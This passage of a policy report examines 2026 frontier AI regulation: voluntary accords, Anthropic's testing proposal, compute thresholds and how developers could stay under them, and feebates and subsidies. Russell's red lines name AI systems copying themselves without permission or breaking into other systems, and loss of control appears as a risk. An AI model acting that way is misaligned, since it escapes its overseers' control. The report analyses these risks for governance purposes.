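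In the spring of 2026, the US government came close to asking for much more. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, describing a possible executive order under which future models with significant security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, that would have been an extreme technology-forcing mandate, because nobody knew how to prove a general model safe. The June order only set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release.

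A voluntary White House accord followed in September. In October the White House and several leading companies released another voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Neither agreement can force companies to develop better safety technology, because a company can drop a promise it finds too expensive without any legal penalty.

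Voluntary promises may still become part of the law. The state laws require frameworks to cover how a developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the New York bill on minimum standards would also have regulators consider best practices. If the companies' joint promises come to count as best practice, the industry will have largely set its own legal standard. That could hold careless developers to a higher standard, but the leading companies are unlikely to agree on one they cannot meet.

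The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. A company that released a model without doing so would owe at least $1 million a day. That penalty would be much harder to ignore than a state one, since a year of violation would cost at least $365 million. But the bill doesn't set a score that models must achieve, so a company could comply even if its model did badly. The bill would leave permanent rules to a later Congress, which would have the test results.

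The White House wants lighter regulation, and its legislative recommendations of March 2026 call for a national law that would override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. If Congress passed such a law without including strong duties, developers could have fewer obligations than they do under the state laws.

### Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests

Anthropic had supported all three state laws, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that publishing plans was no longer enough. He wants independent experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration,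 which can ground unsafe aircraft.

Under Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, a developer would test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the models, and state in a published review whether it agreed. A government agency could intervene if the developer skipped any of these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards in place.

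The agency might then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options, along with several possible limits, such as requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own opinion of the risk. Anthropic also suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version while the independent evaluation industry matures.

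A power to block releases would give developers a consequence they could not ignore, but the standard of "a significant risk" is imprecise. It has no numerical threshold, so two competent evaluators could disagree about the same results. A developer could object to an evaluator's judgement much as carmakers objected to the loosely specified crash dummy. Anthropic's framework provides for rulemaking that could make the standard more exact, but that rulemaking would have to happen before the proposal could set a clear target.

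It is also uncertain how much invention the rule would cause. A developer whose model failed could limit access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and that might protect the public without any advance in safety technology. Developers would have a reason to invent because they would lose revenue by keeping a model from most customers. That incentive would be strongest where the market was large and the danger was hard to separate from ordinary use.

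OpenAI published a rival proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator in OpenAI's version could not block a release, and that most of what the scheme needs to work does not exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own plan and proposes public or pooled funding to help new evaluators get started.

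Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic would be among the first companies that a rule blocking dangerous AI could stop, which counts somewhat against these accusations. But it already has teams that do the kind of testing involved, so it could meet the rule more easily than a fast-growing newcomer.

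### Russell's red lines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a stricter approach. Regulators would list behaviours forbidden to all AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. Before releasing a system, its developer would have to show that it would not do any of these things.

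Russell's proposal differs from Amodei's plan mainly in how it treats a model whose assessment results are unclear. Russell's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the model would stay off the market. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency acts on risk if an assessment finds a significant danger, so the same model could normally be released. Since evidence about the newest models is often unclear, this difference could matter more than the wording of the red lines.

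Ordinary testing would struggle to meet that burden. Suppose a model crosses a line with fixed probability *p* each time someone tries to make it do so. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it does pass them all, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n*. Three thousand attempts without a failure would therefore support a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A claim of less than once in a million would need about 3 million.

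Even that would cover only the kinds of attempt the testers thought of. Real attackers choose whichever method works best and can keep looking for new ones after the test is over. To show that a model will not cross a line, a developer would need stronger evidence, perhaps an understanding of the model's internal workings good enough to rule the behaviour out, or a design that made it impossible.

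Red lines would therefore be fully technology-forcing, because developers would have to invent both the safeguards and the means of proof. They could also become a delayed ban, since no one can say how long that would take. A legislature could reduce this risk by accepting a stated failure rate instead of requiring certainty, then lowering that rate over several years. It would also have to define the red lines carefully. For example, security companies use AI to break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses, so a rule against breaking into computers would have to depend on whether the owner agreed.

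### Would a mandate freeze early assumptions into law?

The usual objection to all such proposals is that legislators who write rules for a young technology lock in today's guesses. Lyons (2025) makes this argument in *Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership*. He cites the US Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony was not liable for its video recorder merely because many people used it to copy films illegally. He thinks American law has done well by letting new technology develop and acting only when someone suffers actual harm. He argues that rules about how to build AI models would make the models more alike, and that compliance costs would protect rich companies from start-ups.

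Lyons is writing about laws against biased AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law, and his argument applies less well to catastrophic risks. He would use existing discrimination law to deal with biased decisions after they happen, which is reasonable when a court can compensate the victim. But this is a poor remedy if a single incident could kill thousands of people or do more damage than the developer could pay for.

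A performance standard also avoids the uniform design he complains about, because it leaves the method to the firm. If a law required only that a model resist a certain kind of attack, one developer might filter its training data, another might monitor its users, and a third might find something new. Lyons himself wants the law to focus on a model's outputs instead of its design. But a performance standard doesn't resolve his point about start-ups, because a small company has to pay for the test whatever method it chooses.

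A performance standard can also contain assumptions, mostly in the choice of what to measure. Amodei opposed detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 for this reason. He thought legislators did not yet know what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law could create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now believes the risks are clear enough for mandatory tests, but still advises against writing rules for dangers that may come next.

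An early version of New York's RAISE Act specifically covered distilled models, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful one in January 2025. CSIS observes that a model made equally powerful by another technique might have escaped the rule. The legislature removed the reference before it could do any harm. A test of how a chatbot answers dangerous questions could also become outdated if the main danger shifted to AI agents that act on their own.

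Governments can limit this by writing the required result into the statute and letting an agency update the test, as the New York bill on minimum standards would do with its annual reviews. However, a court can send back an agency's own standard, as happened with airbags, more easily than one set by the legislature. An AI regulator that can change its test every year can keep up with the technology, but developers can challenge each change.

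## Do compute thresholds cover the right developers?

Compute thresholds identify the largest AI developers fairly well, but the most dangerous models less well. Only a few rich companies can afford the biggest training runs, so regulators can identify them by the number of operations used in training. But the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, and developers have learned to improve models in ways that this count partly or wholly misses.

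### The thresholds so far

Laws most commonly define a frontier model by its training compute, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Third Way. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*).

California's compute threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding these duties by moving model development into a small subsidiary.

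The vetoed SB 1047 added a cost threshold to the same compute threshold. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, training a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices.

| Measure | Status | Training compute | Money test | Who could move the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10^25 | None | European Commission |
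| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the main duties | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties for larger developers | Commerce Department |

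The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, has a threshold that can be adjusted by rule, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a guide from a policy-software company. The bill may still change, since Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that its sponsors were rewriting part of it in November.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

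Ideally, a law would cover the models that could cause a catastrophe, but nobody can observe whether a model could do so before it exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable.

Compute is a convenient compromise. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that for a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also spares small developers, because they can't afford to cross it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, cites the EU AI Act's reasoning that companies should know in advance that a model will cross the threshold, because they have to allocate compute before training starts. They have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office after meeting the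 threshold or learning that they have met it.

A compute threshold, like a speed limit, gives up some accuracy to be easier to enforce. Some drivers are safe at 60 miles an hour and others are dangerous at 40, but police can enforce a limit of 55 far more consistently than a rule to "drive safely". LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and recommends pairing it with a way to update the threshold.

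### Counting the operations

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and the active ones are those it uses on each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A standard approximation puts training compute, C, at six times the number of active parameters, N, times the number of tokens, D:

C = 6ND = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

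The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

This model is well above the EU's threshold and at about a quarter of California's. The formula covers only the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that later stages took 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute. Including those stages would bring this model to between 2.7 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

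If training efficiency triples in a year, a rival could match a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP using only 8 × 10^24. The rival's model would be equally dangerous but fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would also fall below the threshold in a little over two years.

### How the proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article, calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", which occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. A rule can be underinclusive and miss things it ought to cover. In 1992 Congress wrote a home-recording law around digital audio tape and left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. After MP3 players arrived, a court held that the law did not apply to one of them, and the Act was obsolete within six years. A rule can also be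 overinclusive. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

Over time, a compute threshold tends both to miss more dangerous models, because better training methods reduce the compute they need, and to cover more ordinary ones, because cheaper hardware lets more companies train above it. Together, these trends can move quickly. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, fell from $1,000 to $5. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

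SB 1047's price test would have excluded cheap, ordinary models, but it would also have excluded dangerous ones as compute became cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $150 million in one year and that the price halves every two years. Two years later the same training run costs $75 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill no longer covers the resulting model even though it is no safer. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the bill indexed the threshold to inflation and did not let the agency adjust it. The threshold would have risen slowly while the cost of compute fell.

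Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) to reason before replying. The much smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-5 the following year. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind AI models, found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor.

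SB 53 addresses part of this problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original run. It doesn't count the compute used to run the model after release. A reasoning model generally does better on hard problems when it has longer to work on them, so its users can buy extra capability after release. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found that none bases a duty on this compute. Such a duty would be awkward to write, since customers decide how much of that compute to buy, and the developer can't know the amount before training.

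Compute used in distillation is even harder to count. A developer might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then use that model's answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^24. The small model inherits some of what the large one learned, but its own training run is below either threshold. SB 53 does not specify whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one. If it doesn't, the company is still a frontier developer because of its large model, but it does not have to publish a release report for the small one. The law encourages but does not require companies to report serious incidents involving models below its threshold.

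The EU has closed a little of this gap. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model also counts as one, so the Act's basic rules for such models apply to it, although whether it poses systemic risk is a separate question.

*Beyond Training* cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four techniques besides distillation for producing a frontier model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of old models, enlarging a trained model instead of starting afresh, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model is run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the tuning took at least 3 × 10^25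 operations and cost more than $10 million. One per cent of a 10^26 run is 10^24, a thirtieth of the bill's minimum. The bill would still have classed lightly tuned copies as derivatives of the original model, so they would not have been entirely exempt.

### Staying just under the line

All the duties tied to a compute threshold apply once a developer exceeds it by a single operation. A higher rate of income tax, by contrast, usually applies only to income above a certain level, so nobody is worse off for earning one dollar more.

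Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and complying with the EU's rules would cost it $5 million. It can avoid the rules by cutting the run by about 5 per cent, to just below the 10^25 threshold, which would probably make the model only slightly worse. If the lower quality would cost it less than $5 million in sales, the company is better off with the smaller run. The public then gets a model that is almost as capable but has none of the required safeguards.

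The temptation to stay under a compute threshold is strongest for companies already close to it. A leading developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to cut that run's compute by 90 per cent to get under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and would fall far behind its competitors. Mid-sized developers are therefore more likely than the largest ones to avoid a law by limiting their compute.

A company 5 per cent over a compute threshold could get under it without shortening its training run, by interpreting the definition of training compute in its own favour. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a legal definition has to settle. One is whether to count the compute used when existing models generate training data for new ones. Another is whether to count repeated work when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Regulators would have to audit training records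 in detail to check a company's answers, which would take up scarce staff without making any model safer.

A limited search found no study showing that AI developers deliberately keep their training runs below a legal threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of the incentive to do so but give no example. Outsiders would find the practice difficult to detect, because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and a developer might train a model just under the threshold because it couldn't afford a larger one.

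The closest documented parallel to a developer keeping a model under a compute threshold involves chip exports. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. The department banned those a year later, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, promised to control any further redesign "the very next day". Nvidia's response shows that a company will design a product around a numerical limit when a large market depends on it, but an AI developer facing only testing and reporting duties has much less at stake.

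The EU's rules somewhat weaken the incentive to stay just below the compute threshold, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. California has no such power. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late changes to SB 53 excluded models below the compute threshold.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to how much they spend. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then address all of a covered company's risky activities, whatever the size of each model.

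A threshold based on company spending would have covered o1-mini, since OpenAI would have been regulated whichever model it released. It also suits risks that don't come from a single model. Dozens of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, and a company could fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Frontier companies also change more slowly than their models, so a spending threshold should need fewer updates. Banking and insurance regulators already focus largely on companies rather than individual products.

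A spending threshold misses dangerous models from developers that spend less. A company that distilled a powerful model for $50 million would fall far below a $1 billion threshold, even if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. California's legislators accepted a similar gap when they set a $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53. In the bill's findings, they acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this might require another law. They had earlier set the threshold at $100 million but raised it to meet opponents' objections, sparing more companies the cost of compliance.

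A revenue test can also miss a company that trains a powerful model before it sells anything. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers would not count as a large developer in California, however much compute it used. A spending test would cover it, but revenue is easier to check because companies already report it. To apply a spending test, a regulator would have to decide which spending counts as advanced AI research. Under the sample wording, that depends partly on whether the work has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad, human-like abilities. A company near the spending threshold could classify some of its research as ordinary product development.

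Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines a compute threshold with financial tests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply to developers of very large models that also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a start-up that spends that much but has no customers. But the proposal keeps the weaknesses of a compute threshold, and a big company that stayed below the threshold would be exempt however much it spent.

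### Using capability as the trigger

A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as planning a large cyberattack. This criterion is closest to what legislators care about, and it would not become outdated as training grew more efficient. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI standards centre develop and update such a definition.

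The drawback is that developers would learn whether the law applied to them only after building and testing the model. Some of the most worrying behaviour may emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure, and experts still disagree about which results should count as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Governments and the public still depend heavily on developers for this information, so a rule that discouraged testing could leave everyone knowing less about the risks.

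A separate duty to test would reduce that problem, but the law would then need another way to decide who must test, such as a compute threshold. In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose one. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold. On paper, these rules correct both errors of a fixed threshold. But they depend on the Commission noticing an efficient model that its developer had no duty to announce, and on officials having enough expertise to judge capability case by case. Companies near the threshold also have less certainty than they would under a fixed one.

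### Letting regulators move the line

The EU's law requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In California, only the legislature can change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general do this, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology.

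American export controls on supercomputers show how hard it is to keep a compute threshold up to date. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. It raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, roughly 436 times the original limit. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work, but the government kept using the same measure until 2006.

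Raising the threshold helped when ordinary computers had become faster, but it could not help once the metric stopped tracking what the government wanted to control. An AI threshold has a similar problem. Raising it exempts more ordinary models but also more dangerous models trained with less compute, while lowering it covers more of both.

Regulators could address this by changing how they count compute as well as where they set the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers "effective compute", which gives a developer's operations more weight when its training methods are more efficient. In the earlier example, the rival used 8 × 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient, so its effective compute would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold. But a regulator would have to estimate that factor of three, and companies closely guard the details of their training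 methods.

Frequent changes to a threshold are hard for agencies to make and for developers to plan around. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and then wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. The Commerce Department waived the waiting period when it banned Nvidia's modified chips, but it was acting on national security grounds and had still taken a year to respond. A company might start a training run below the threshold and find, months later, that regulators have lowered the threshold and the run now exceeds it.

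California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers could tell in advance that a definition applied to them, how simple the definition would be to use, and whether outsiders could verify who it covered. A capability test would do poorly on all three criteria, so the department has good reason to recommend another numerical threshold.

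## What do subsidies and surcharges add to a mandate?

A mandate alone gives a developer no reason to act except to avoid missing the target. A surcharge can reward each step towards the target, a subsidy can make safety work cheaper, and a levy can pay for the regulator that checks the results. New York and Illinois have adopted levies, and some governments give grants for safety research. But none of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU charges a developer more for a less safe model, so the case for such a charge rests largely on theory. In formal models, such payments could help, but a badly aimed subsidy could make AI more dangerous.

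### Rewarding partial progress

Suppose a law requires a model to resist 90 per cent of a tester's attacks, and a developer that misses the target must pay $100 million. One developer's model resists 60 per cent. The developer could raise that to 80 per cent by spending $30 million, but doesn't know how to reach 90. It gains nothing by improving, because it would owe the $100 million either way.

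If the law instead charged $5 million for each percentage point of shortfall, the developer would owe $150 million now and $50 million after the improvement. It would spend the $30 million to save $100 million.

Subsidies and surcharges can also change this kind of decision. In the earlier externality example, $10 million of safety spending would have saved the developer only $2 million on average. A subsidy of a little over $8 million, or a surcharge of the same size on leaving the risk in place, would make the spending worthwhile for the developer.

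A surcharge makes risky models less profitable, so companies may build fewer of them, while a subsidy makes the business more attractive and may draw in new competitors. A subsidy can also pay for work that a developer would have done anyway. If a company had already budgeted $100 million for safety, it could accept a $20 million grant, cut its own contribution to $80 million and do no extra safety work.

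The best instrument for a problem depends partly on why the developer hasn't solved it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish "direct alignment", where a system pursues its operator's goals, from "social alignment", where it also takes account of everyone else it affects. Their example is a social network's recommendation system that holds users' attention but increases political polarization. A research grant would probably change little there, because the system already does what the operator wants, whereas a surcharge would give the operator a reason to change it. A developer that can't get its model to follow instructions already has a strong commercial reason to fix the problem, and may need research money more than another penalty.

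A developer can pay a surcharge and still release its model, so a surcharge is better suited to models that fall slightly short of the mandate than to models that give real help with a biological weapon. A law could block the release of any model below a minimum standard and apply the surcharge only to models above it.

### How a feebate works

A feebate combines a surcharge with a subsidy. Firms that score below a benchmark pay, and firms that score above it receive the money. Each firm's payment is:

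payment = rate × volume × (benchmark − score)

A negative payment is a rebate. The payments and rebates balance exactly when the benchmark is the average score, weighted by each firm's volume.

Suppose two AI companies have volumes of 60 and 40, where each unit is $100 million of annual sales. The first scores 0.5 on a safety test and the second scores 0.8. The benchmark is (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.8) ÷ 100, or 0.62. At a rate of $10 million, the first company pays 10 × 60 × 0.12, or $72 million, which is 1.2 per cent of its sales. The second company receives the same $72 million.

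Now suppose the first company lifts its score to 0.6 by test preparation alone. The benchmark rises to 0.68, and the payments shrink:

| Company | Volume | Original score | Original payment | New score | New payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.5 | Pays $72 million | 0.6 | Pays $48 million |
| Second | 40 | 0.8 | Receives $72 million | 0.8 | Receives $48 million |

The first company saves $24 million without making its model any safer, and the second loses $24 million although its model is as good as before. A real improvement of the same size would also have saved the first company $24 million, so it will choose whichever is cheaper.

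The company saved less than it would have under a fixed benchmark, because raising its own score also raised the benchmark. With the benchmark fixed at 0.62, it would have saved $60 million. When the benchmark moves, a company keeps only a share of that saving equal to its rivals' share of the market, here 40 per cent. A company with 90 per cent of the market would keep a tenth, and a monopolist would pay nothing whatever its score, because it would always match the benchmark. This is a weakness in an industry with only a few leading developers.

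A government could fix the benchmark in advance, but then the scheme might not balance. In the example, it would collect $12 million from the first company and owe the second $72 million. France's 2008 feebate on new cars ran a deficit because buyers switched to low-emission models faster than the government had expected. Sweden avoided this problem in 1992 with a charge on nitrogen oxides from large boilers. Plants pay for each kilogram they emit, and the government returns nearly all the money to them in proportion to the energy they produce.

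A feebate complements a mandate because it keeps rewarding progress after a company meets the target. It can't replace the mandate, since it rewards a company only for being safer than its rivals. If both companies scored 0.1, neither would pay anything.

Feebates also suit pollution better than catastrophes. A boiler that runs half as much emits about half as much, so it makes sense to scale its fee or rebate by volume. But a model with few customers could still help one of them cause a disaster. If a third company with a volume of 1 and a score of 0 joined the example, it would pay only about $6 million, even if its model was by far the most dangerous of the three.

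### Can dearer compute make AI safer?

Since safety is hard to measure, a government might charge for compute instead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) analyses the effect of such a charge on a race between developers. In its model, each developer buys compute at a set price and divides it between safety and performance. A developer with better performance is more likely to win the race, but everyone loses if there is a disaster.

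Call the compute that a developer spends on safety *x* and the compute it spends on performance *y*. The model has two main equations:

performance = B × *y*^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × *x*^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by about 1.5 per cent.

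Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

odds = (A ÷ B^θ) × *x*^α ÷ *y*^(θβ)

Multiplying both kinds of spending by *c* therefore multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by *c*^(α − θβ). If θ is greater than α/β, this exponent is negative, so a larger budget split in the same way makes a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, raising the price of compute improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

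Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. A developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 4 to 1). A compute tax then leads it to halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, its chance rises to about 83 per cent. If θ is 0.5, its chance falls to about 77 per cent, because the tax has cut useful safety work more than it has reduced the danger.

Nobody knows the value of θ for the most serious risks. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves with compute in a regular way, and acknowledge that this has been studied much less than performance. They mention one study in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size, which may be a sign that safety can keep up with performance. But a chatbot's harmless answers are weak evidence that a much more capable system would stay under control. A compute tax would therefore be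 risky if its only purpose were safety.

### Which developer should get a subsidy?

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the developer that cares most about safety can backfire. If a careful company gets cheaper compute, a less careful rival may cut its own safety spending to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to offset the added danger.

Which developer it is better to subsidize depends on what "careful" means. If the careful developer is the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, subsidizing it is better than subsidizing its rival, provided that their beliefs differ enough and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. This no longer holds if each developer might cause a disaster independently. If the careful developer is instead the one that expects a disaster to be more costly, it is often better to subsidize its less careful rival. The subsidy gives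 the rival a larger lead and so reduces the pressure on it to neglect safety, which the careful developer would have neglected little anyway.

A modest subsidy to one of two otherwise identical developers can reduce safety, but a large enough one can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes. The subsidized developer gets so far ahead that rivals can hardly compete, so it can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that only the winner is rewarded. A company that also earned more from a better AI model, as real companies do, would still have a reason to spend on performance. The government would also be choosing a winner and giving it a near-monopoly, which brings dangers that the theoretical model leaves out.

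Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values rather than proving them mathematically. The developers in the model know each other's circumstances, buy only compute, and cannot enter or leave the race. The most important limit for policy is that a developer can spend the subsidized compute on performance as well as safety. A grant that paid only for safety research might work better, although the developer could still move its own money elsewhere. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper compute in return for committing to a level of safety, which would bring the subsidy closer to a mandate.

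### Punishments and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of race to compare penalties with rewards. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

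If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the need for incentives depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is above about 78 per cent, most developers choose safety without encouragement. When it is below about 33 per cent, developers as a group do better by skipping precautions, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional loss (they break even at about 33 per cent, since 1.5 times a two-thirds chance of success is 1). Between those levels, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway, so this is the range where incentives are needed.

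A safe developer in the model can slow down a careless rival as punishment, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge. It can also speed up another safe developer as a reward, by lending staff or expertise. Either choice slows the developer that makes it. Han and colleagues find that punishment reduces unsafe behaviour across a wider range of conditions than rewards do, even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards need to speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. They also invite free riding, since a safe developer does best by accepting help and giving none.

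When the risk is low, punishment can suppress fast development that would have left the developers better off. Rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong penalties when it is clearly dangerous, as with new aircraft and medical products.

That advice is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. Suppose it also caused outsiders losses 25 times as large as a safe developer's gain, matching the ratio of outsiders' losses to the developer's in the earlier externality example. By the same simple arithmetic, society would benefit from skipping precautions only if the risk were below about 2 per cent, instead of 33. Over-regulation would then be a much smaller worry. In the model, rivals also impose the incentives on each other, whereas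 a government could fund rewards from taxes without slowing any developer down.

### Proposals to tax AI

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, July 2026) gives three reasons for taxing AI. A tax can pay for oversight, move money from those who profit from AI to those it harms, and discourage harmful activity by making companies pay for the harm. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit payments, and companies already employ people to file returns. Even a small firm could often comply without hiring a new team, which is less likely under most AI safety rules.

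In the United States, a surcharge might also pass when a mandate could not, because Congress can pass taxes through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. But reconciliation is for taxes and spending, so a safety test would probably need a separate law, and a surcharge on failing the test would be of little use without that law.

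Most of the American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. Virginia has approved what appears to be the country's first tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. These schemes could raise money for safety research or regulation but would not reward a company for making its models safer.

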